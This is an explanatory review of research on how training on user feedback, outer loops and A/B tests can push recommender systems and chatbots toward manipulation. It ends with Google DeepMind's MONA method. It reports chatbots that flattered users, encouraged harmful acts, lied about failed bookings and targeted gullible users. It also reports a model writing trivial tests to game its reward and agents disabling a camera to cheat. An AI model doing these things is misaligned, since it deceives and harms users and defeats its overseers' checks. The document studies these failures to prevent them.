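| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward by 0.5 at the present step and lowers it by 1 at the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating represents giving up reward now for better conditions later, as a recommender system might do by changing its audience. A truly myopic agent considers only the present reward and should defect, so Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure.

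Agents with a discount factor of 0 almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second optimisation process that compares whole agents. They used population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but many populations now cooperated, especially when they were large (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 agents) and the outer loop compared agents often.

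The outer loop favoured cooperation because an agent's score when agents are compared depends partly on its earlier actions. An agent that switches to defection gains 0.5 for one step and then drops to −0.5, below all the agents that kept cooperating. Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over several steps.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step, so a longer time span could not be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that correlation between an agent's successive choices also contributed, and tested this using Q-learning with no outer loop. The Q-learning agents looked only one step ahead and could not observe their previous choice. Because they mostly repeated themselves, defection usually followed defection and earned −0.5, while cooperation usually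 followed cooperation and earned 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents settled on cooperating most of the time. This required a particular starting point, without which they always learned to defect, but once cooperation appeared, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

The same error could occur in Bob's recommender system, though nobody has tested this. Suppose the system cannot observe which state Bob is in and repeats its previous action nine times in ten. Conspiracy theories then get an average rating of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, because Bob usually already believes them when he sees them. Inaction gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A one-step system that relied on these averages would show conspiracy theories to everyone, including Bob when he hates them. The earlier conclusion that a one-step system would not make the first push therefore holds only if the system can observe which state Bob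 is in.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would click on, and the site used those predictions to choose the article at the top of the page. When a user saw an article there, users of that type became more interested in its topic. How often they came back also changed, depending on how much the article interested them.

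The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the same starting audience, and repeated the experiment 20 times. In one condition, the recommenders learned from clicks. In the other, an outer loop also replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the audience also changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Better prediction alone does not explain these larger changes, because among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Below that level, recommenders with the outer loop changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit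 the incentive.

As in the other simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users changed. The results also depended on a fairly even starting audience and on loyalty changing faster than interests. Still, unlike Bob's example, the experiment shows that a service can raise its average rating by losing the people it serves badly, even if nobody who stays has changed their mind.

### Moving systems between users

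Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. A developer trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, the benefit goes to the learner that enters that copy next, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the one that made the sacrifice.

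In the cooperation game, context swapping brought behaviour close to what it had been without an outer loop. But with ten agents and a comparison after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling on cooperation.

The technique failed on the simulated news site. When the researchers combined it with the outer loop, users changed about as fast and as far as before. Without the outer loop, it mainly hindered learning. They think the technique does not suit this setting because the audiences diverge, so what works for one may be wrong for another. Groups of real users would presumably also diverge if different systems had been shaping them.

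### Retraining and A/B tests

The cycle of release and retraining is also an outer loop, and so is a company's choice of which version to release.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that retraining can bring back a long horizon in recommender systems that predict a long-term measure. They give the example of YouTube in 2016, which optimised the time a user spent watching over a whole session. For a user in situation s, such a system estimates

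Q(s, a) = the watch time expected in the session if it recommends video a now

and picks the video with the highest estimate. It does not plan beyond that video. But the watch time that follows also depends on what the system recommends later. The company records what happened, retrains the estimates and releases the new version, whose later recommendations are better at extending the session. The next round of estimates reflects that improvement, and so on. If the estimates are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

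Carroll and colleagues add that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real services filter and reorder recommendations. Even so, they suggest treating the longest period the measure covers as the system's true horizon. A developer who wants myopic training therefore has to check both what each score includes and how many scores the algorithm adds up.

Retraining can also work like reinforcement learning when nobody has written down a reward. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt planning puzzles, kept only its valid solutions, and trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles in each of three domains. They prove that this is a special case of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward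 of 1 for each kept solution and 0 for each discarded one. A program checked the solutions in their experiment. When users decide which outputs to keep or share, their choices become the reward, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward is hard to understand or control. They did not test whether such a reward leads to manipulation.

A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to separate groups of users and compares the results, resemble the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Suppose a company tests two one-step systems on users like Bob for 30 steps. One never shows a conspiracy theory. The other has a fault that makes it show one to every new user, after which it behaves myopically and therefore keeps showing them. The faulty version receives a total of 2,800 points from its users, and the other receives 300. A company that chooses by the total will release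 the faulty version, although neither system looked ahead. If the company chose by ratings at the first step, it would reject the faulty version, which receives −100 at that step while the other receives 10.

If a company chooses versions by later satisfaction or by how many users return, the length of its test can therefore act as a horizon. This is an inference from theory and simulations, not from tests on human users. A company that compares two or three candidates also selects much less strongly than an outer loop with 1,000 agents, and it can favour manipulation only if one candidate already manipulates more than the others. Moving users between versions during the test would apply the idea behind context swapping, but it would also make real long-term benefits, such as trust that a version has earned, harder to detect.

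OpenAI faced such a choice when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The *New York Times* reported that users preferred the responses of a candidate version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily (reprinted in the Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate users. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, good results in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to launch the update despite testers' doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the released model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after release.

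In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Choosing versions by a longer-term measure might not solve this problem. HH had also done well on daily return, which does not show whether people came back because they found it useful, enjoyed the flattery, or had come to depend on it.

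## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' ratings of their replies?

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so we cannot isolate the effect of users' ratings from that episode. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested that effect in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took safety-trained chatbots and trained them further on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the chatbots were encouraging users to take drugs and lying about restaurant bookings. Most of what they learned was flattery or deception. Only one of the simulation's four settings comes close to testing whether a chatbot will change a user to earn better ratings later.

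### Training on simulated thumbs

Thumbs are free for a developer to collect, but they do not suit standard RLHF, which compares two replies to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only separate sets of good and bad examples. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current chatbot talked to a new batch of simulated users.
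2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO made replies like those in the first group more likely, and replies like those in the second group less likely.

The next round began with the updated chatbot, much as a company might repeatedly release and retrain a product. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, and the chatbot never saw the same situation twice.

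| Setting | The simulated user | Opening situations | Replies per conversation | Average rating before and after training | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Is tempted to do something harmful and wants approval | 76,800 | 1 | 4.3 → 8.6 | To encourage it |
| Political questions | Asks for an opinion in words that reveal their own | 12,800 | 1 | 6.8 → 9.6 | To agree, however extreme the view |
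| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | 2 | 2.9 → 8.3 | To hide the failure |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | 25,600 | 2 | 8.4 → 9.5 | To make it sound harmless |

In every setting, the simulated user rated the latest reply immediately, so the feedback was per-action. In therapy-talk and political questions, the conversation ended after one reply, which made the training myopic. In the other two settings, a conversation's score was the average of its ratings, and KTO used that score to reinforce both replies. A better rating of the second reply could therefore help reinforce the first, which amounts to a horizon of two steps. The simulated users never rated a conversation as a whole, so the experiment does not test outcome-level feedback.

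### Flattery and false bookings

Before this training, Llama behaved well except in some action-advice cases. Afterwards, it gave users dangerous encouragement. In one therapy-talk example, a chef who has survived an overdose asks about taking a little heroin to cook better for a visiting food critic, and the trained chatbot calls it a great idea. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she could take medication from work and sell it, the chatbot advises her on how to avoid being noticed. In a political-questions example, a user hints that change sometimes requires violence, and the chatbot praises Stalin.

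These are cases of flattery, often called sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they already want to hear. In the first version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reproduce the instructions for the simulated users. In the overspending topic, for example, the rating model's instructions specify that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The chatbot could not change that instruction, and the conversation ended after one reply, so it could not have gained reward by shifting the user's preferences. Myopic training did not protect against the flattery, because the flattery was rewarded immediately.

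In booking assistance, the chatbot mainly learned to deceive users. For example, a couple asks it to book a table at a restaurant. The booking tool reports that the reservation system is down, which the couple cannot see, and the chatbot tells them it has booked their table for 7.30. They still want the same dinner, but now they falsely believe that they have a reservation. The simulated users rated the chatbot before they could go to the restaurant and discover the lie, so it did not lower the rating.

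The chatbot's standing instructions may have made this easier to learn, because they stated that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. But they also told the chatbot not to give ticket details without a successful search, so it disobeyed them when it invented a booking.

Sometimes the chatbot ignored the error and asked for more details. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The second tactic is closer to changing what the user wants, at least for one trip, and it shows that a system may try to change a preference simply because it cannot satisfy it.

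Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They considered the existing term "feedback tampering" but thought it better suited to deeper, more lasting changes, such as those to a person's values. In their view, the chatbots mostly exploited flaws already in the users' ratings.

### Advice that changes what the user does next

In action-advice, simulated users have not yet decided what to do. One, an organ transplant recipient, asks whether it would be safe to skip a day of anti-rejection medication. The chatbot answers, and the user rates the answer. Another model then estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to choose at random whether they do. The user reports the decision and how it felt, the chatbot replies, and the user rates that reply too.

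The researchers wrote the simulation so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience. They also told the rating model that the user was emotional and would rate replies based on feelings. A user who took the action was therefore likely to give the second reply a higher rating.

The trained chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and many more users took those actions. It told the transplant patient to trust their gut. When the patient skipped the medication and reported feeling free, the chatbot congratulated them enthusiastically.

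This setting has the causal chain that a control incentive requires. The chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, which affects their mood and then their next rating. If we count moods as part of a user's cognitive state, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues do, the chatbot is influencing that state in a way that earns it higher ratings.

But a user's decision and mood can change without their preferences changing. The patient wanted relief from side effects and wanted to keep the organ, and may still want both. The instructions for judging replies also stayed the same, so the chatbot could not make the user a more lenient judge in any lasting way. The first reply's rating also counted, so some of the improvement may have come from reassurance that the user liked immediately. The rise from 8.4 to 9.5 does not show how much came from this and how much from the user's later mood.

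Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is somewhat unrealistic, because harmful actions consistently lead to better ratings. In reality, some people who try gambling lose their money the first evening. The researchers argue that a chatbot might learn to recognise people who are likely to enjoy the action at first and encourage only them, depending on how predictable those experiences are and what the chatbot knows about the user. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and did not try to estimate how often it would occur in practice. In the transplant case, the score includes the pleasant day without side effects but not any later rejection of the organ.

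The theoretical prediction that a long horizon makes changing users worthwhile remains largely untested for chatbots. Williams and colleagues tried longer conversations, with horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They think their training method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon.

Behaviour the chatbot learned in one setting could carry over to another. After training only on action-advice, it also lied about bookings, and its average rating in booking assistance rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Similar harmful behaviour emerged when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

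### When only 2 per cent of users are gameable

Presumably not everyone with a drug problem wants a chatbot's permission to relapse, so Williams and colleagues added therapy-talk users who preferred honest advice. A chatbot trained only on the gameable users did very badly with this group, whose average rating fell from 6.8 to 1.4. To do well with both groups, it would have to tell them apart.

In the mixed experiments, each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest. The average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 among gameable users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among everyone else, so a company that looked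 only at average ratings would have seen an improvement.

In two conversations that differ only in the user's character traits, Mateo, a restaurant owner, asks for help because he keeps shouting at his staff and his wife. In one, the notes describe him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the chatbot helps him do so. In the other, they describe him as believing that the chatbot's advice is infallible, and it tells him that he should shout more and that his wife should be more submissive.

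The word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues in populations where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullibility notes. In another version, both groups started with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others, so it mistakenly harmed some people who wanted honest advice.

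This targeting depends on information about the person rating the reply. An ordinary user may have told the chatbot about a divorce, a debt or a medical diagnosis. A company's annotators typically tell it nothing about themselves, so it can learn from their ratings only tricks that work on annotators in general.

Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, it recommended methamphetamine in 19 of 20 attempts, despite notes that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Some of the written reasoning included explicit plans to exploit a user's dependence. Although this looks like intent, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces a reply, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

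### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues tested whether developers could keep training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while preventing the worst behaviour. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, but this helped little, even when such examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

Adding safety data made the therapy-talk chatbot look safer on general tests. One test measures whether a model changes its factual answers to please the user, with higher scores indicating more sycophancy. The original model scored 0.14, and the chatbot trained with added safety data scored 0.06, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. This chatbot also scored better than the original on a second sycophancy test and on a toxicity test. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original on all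 three. General tests like these contain few of the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a chatbot treats vulnerable users well.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each training step, whatever the users had thought of them. They tried four versions:

- a simple question about whether the replies were harmful
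- a long list of principles to check the replies against
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed
- the simple question again, but with rejected conversations used as examples of what not to do

These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In booking assistance, they stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but led to a subtler problem, because it learned to discourage people from booking instead. In one example, a user wants a film festival pass but worries about reading subtitles. When the booking tool fails, the chatbot doesn't mention the failure and suggests that watching several subtitled films might be tiring and that a trailer would be a good place to start.

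This happened even though the judge could see the error and had been told explicitly that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. The filter removed a behaviour that created a false belief, and the chatbot replaced it with one that influenced what the user wanted. This can be harder to detect, because a lie about a booking is easy to discover on the night, while a user who has decided not to go to the festival may never learn about the error.

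In therapy-talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, even though it had trained only on borderline cases that the judge considered harmless. Williams and colleagues do not fully explain this. A likely reason is that, among the conversations that passed the filter, the slightly more indulgent ones still received better ratings, and the chatbot extended that pattern. If so, a developer would have to check whether the acceptable examples favor indulgence, as well as remove the unacceptable ones.

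### When a rating rewards the wrong part of a reply

A thumbs up applies to a whole reply, including parts the user did not care about or notice. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen a bias that no rater wants. It defines alignment tampering as a process in which a model influences the preference data used to train it, so that RLHF amplifies undesired behaviour. Despite the name, the model does not need to know that it is being trained.

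The researchers deliberately built a model with this problem. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to give either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor reply that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked sets of four replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each set became a training pair. Only the preferred reply mentioned AI in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12 per cent. When people ranked replies in the same way, the figures were 36 and 1.3 per cent.

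When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But its rankings recorded only which reply was better, and the reward model trained on them learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality. After reinforcement learning, the share of replies mentioning AI rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

In another test, the researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This amplified all nine of the more worrying biases they tried, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation. Choosing the best of 16 replies raised the share mentioning AI from 11 to 33 per cent when those replies were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

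More robust reward models did not solve the problem. Two of them limited the bias to 59 and 67 per cent of replies, but the resulting models also improved less, scoring 64 and 70 per cent in comparisons with the starting model. A third method scored above 90 per cent, but the bias appeared in every reply. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether quality and bias are linked in this way in normal training.

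This mechanism differs from preference shift because the raters' judgement never changes and the bias itself does not increase the model's reward. But it suggests that per-action feedback could reinforce manipulation even when the model has no incentive to manipulate. If a chatbot's most helpful replies also happened to promote a political view, users who rated them highly for their helpfulness could train it to promote that view more often. A one-step horizon would not prevent this. The experiment did not test whether such replies would change users' opinions.

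### The extra reward signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Both observations fit the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but OpenAI describes several interacting causes and does not say how much each contributed.

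OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also favourable, but it was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If those ratings reward flattery in training, they will also tend to favour a flattering model in a test.

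Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. Restoring the previous version then took about a day. The company later promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The main failure was flattery, with some insincerity close to deception. Neither of its accounts includes evidence that users' preferences changed. The model was also in general use for only a few days, so the episode is a poor test of gradual influence.

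### What real users have rewarded

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on a platform run by Chai Research, which had published work on training chatbots for engagement. Williams and colleagues think screenshots of the conversations resemble the behaviour in their simulations and that engagement training could have contributed. But companion apps like these may also attract unusually vulnerable users, and the resemblance doesn't show what caused the chatbots' behaviour.

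There is broader evidence from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which they divided into three kinds:

- a conversation could give the user distorted beliefs about reality
- the user hands moral or other value judgements to the chatbot
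- the user hands over decisions or actions that should express their own values

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Claude sometimes confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

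The researchers examined conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs up at a higher rate than the baseline, for all three kinds. This is the clearest sign here that real users' immediate ratings can favour replies that may be bad for them. It does not show that users gave the thumbs up for the harmful part of a reply, since a person in distress might also be grateful for patience and warmth. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may have a robust desire to defer to a chatbot.

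The study also does not show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the behaviour. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the feedback data over the year, particularly after May 2025, but the kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. Replacing users' ratings with such a model would therefore not reliably remove the problem.

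The first kind of disempowerment concerns beliefs, and includes both flattery and deception. The second is closer to preference shift, because someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot what is right may come to adopt its values. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations. They did not track users' values before and after using Claude, so they could not tell whether those values had changed.

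There were some cases of actual harm. Several users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later came back with regrets, saying the words had not been their own or that they should have trusted their intuition. These users could still recognise that the message did not fit what they wanted. A thumbs up given when the draft first appeared would have recorded only that they liked it at the time.

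## Does it help if an overseer judges each action for its likely consequences?

A developer could ask an overseer to judge each reply by its likely consequences, rather than asking users how they feel about it when it arrives, and train the system on those judgements one action at a time. Training would still be myopic, since the system would optimise only the rating of its current action, but the overseer would consider later effects when giving that rating.

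### Approval-directed agents

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out this idea in a 2014 essay, also available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an agent called Arthur works for a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur learns to predict his ratings.

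If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. He takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits the quality of his decisions. Christiano expects this to matter less than people might fear, because the Hugh that Arthur imagines can have hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants, and Arthur can help the real Hugh become a better judge.

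The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under his car, but believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, so Arthur waits. Similarly, an assistant whose advice delights 99 users and ruins one needs an overseer who rates ruinous advice far below advice that is merely not the best.

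Christiano argues that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements, since Arthur only looks for the action he expects Hugh to rate highest. But Christiano adds that if Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters later, Arthur's predictions depend partly on what he expects to do himself, because his actions affect what Hugh will say. In the Arbital essay, Christiano also warns that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, so he prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours.

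### How MONA works

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps that work only in combination. One example is the simulated recommender system that showed partisan users articles they disliked and later collected extra clicks.

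In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

Myopic training drops everything after the first term and maximises r(s_i, a_i) alone. MONA then adds an approval term and maximises

rᴵ(s_i, a_i) + rᴬ(s_i, a_i)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the future.

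The overseer's extra term can correct a weakness of plain myopic training, which produces a system that never gives Diana, who is tired, a first nudge to exercise. Diana rates the nudge −100, but if an overseer who believes the exercise will do her good adds 120, the nudge scores 20 and inaction scores 10. The same overseer can choose to add nothing for showing Bob conspiracy theories, even though his ratings are the same as Diana's.

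The overseer is not allowed to look at what the action leads to, but can reason about it, ask the system to explain itself, or commission a research team. The discussion under a companion blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, includes one small exception: the overseer of an agent that operates a computer could safely see the immediate result of a click. When the researchers let approval depend on how the rest of a task turned out, multi-step reward hacking returned.

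An overseer who simply forecasts the user's later ratings can still reward manipulation, even if training never uses real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected total of later rewards under the best long-term policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good over the long term, which they offer as evidence that myopic training need not perform badly. Suppose, however, that the rewards are Bob's own ratings over ten steps. Converting him by showing him a conspiracy theory earns −100 now, and an accurate forecast adds 900, for a total of 800. Inaction earns 10, and the forecast adds 700 because the system could still convert him one step later, for a total of 710. To avoid favoring conversion, the overseer has to judge whether Bob's future is good rather than predict how the future Bob will rate it.

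### Which incentives disappear

The paper's Theorem 3.1 applies Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives. With ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state and reward lies on a causal path from the action to the reward, so the system has a control incentive over all of them. With MONA, only the present state, the immediate reward and the present approval lie on such a path, so the system has no control incentive over later states or rewards, including later approval.

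The eating assistant therefore does not improve today's score by making Alice easier to please next week, but it can do so by convincing the overseer that fast food would be good for her. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for example by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well.

They also state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply is a single action that is rewarded immediately. The therapy-talk training by Williams and colleagues was already myopic, so a shorter horizon would have changed nothing. In their action-advice simulation, MONA would have stopped the user's positive second rating from reinforcing the earlier advice, but reassurance could still have been rewarded immediately.

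The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained system may behave differently. A system could take the first step of a harmful plan for an unrelated reason and then be rewarded for the second. The companion post adds that the route to a harmful result might look best to humans at every step, or that a model might have acquired its own goals and act to commit its later self to them. The latter concern draws heavily on earlier criticism by the researcher Richard Ngo.

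### An agent that writes its own tests

To test MONA in practice, the researchers gave short Python problems to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but had no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program. Its reward for this step was the share of its own tests the program passed, minus a penalty for length.

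The model could therefore make the second step easier by writing lenient tests in the first, much as a recommender system can earn better ratings later by changing the user who gives them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They think this instruction subtly affected what the model learned.

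They trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores. Under ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it. Under MONA, the score for the tests served as the approval, and each score reinforced only its own step.

Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA but produced programs that did worse on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function.

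Both versions received a score for every action, so the shorter horizon prevented the cheating, not per-action feedback alone. Similarly, in a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to secretly pass forbidden information from one step to the next, and MONA did not.

In a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Daniel Filan asked why the MONA model did not write easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores, although it was not instructed to. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. So the method seems to work only if the overseer rates the preparatory step at least slightly lower than the honest one. An overseer may do that for a strange-looking set of tests, but a user who enjoys the first compliment would rate the preparatory step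 higher.

MONA also did not prevent a trick that took only one step. In the second step, the model sometimes wrote a program that merely listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to keep this from increasing the model's reward.

### Varying the horizon and the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2 points. The second point is worth more than the penalty for all 50 moves the game allows.

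The simulated overseer scored each move by how well an agent following the intended strategy could do afterwards. The researchers then added random noise to represent poor foresight.

With accurate approval, agents with a one-step horizon pushed in one box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to succeed, but they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

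MONA also removed cheating that an agent had already learned. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, it learned to push in a single box after further training with MONA. This makes it less likely that the method works only by keeping agents from discovering how to cheat.

Longer horizons were safe in a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. A developer who does not know how many steps it takes to manipulate a user cannot calculate a safe horizon this way, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

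The overseer in this game knew the intended strategy perfectly before the researchers added noise. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this overseer with a program that had to learn what to approve from examples. In data Heath re-examined from the original experiments, agents trained with a neural network cheated 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, agents also never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

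Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Longer training could produce either a competent agent or one that cheats.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods against deception by AI agents. But none of these experiments includes a person whose preferences can change. Heath thinks a short horizon would suit recommender systems that slowly shift what users like, but expects it to be hard to find an approval signal that reflects what users genuinely value.

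### Asking about a different action

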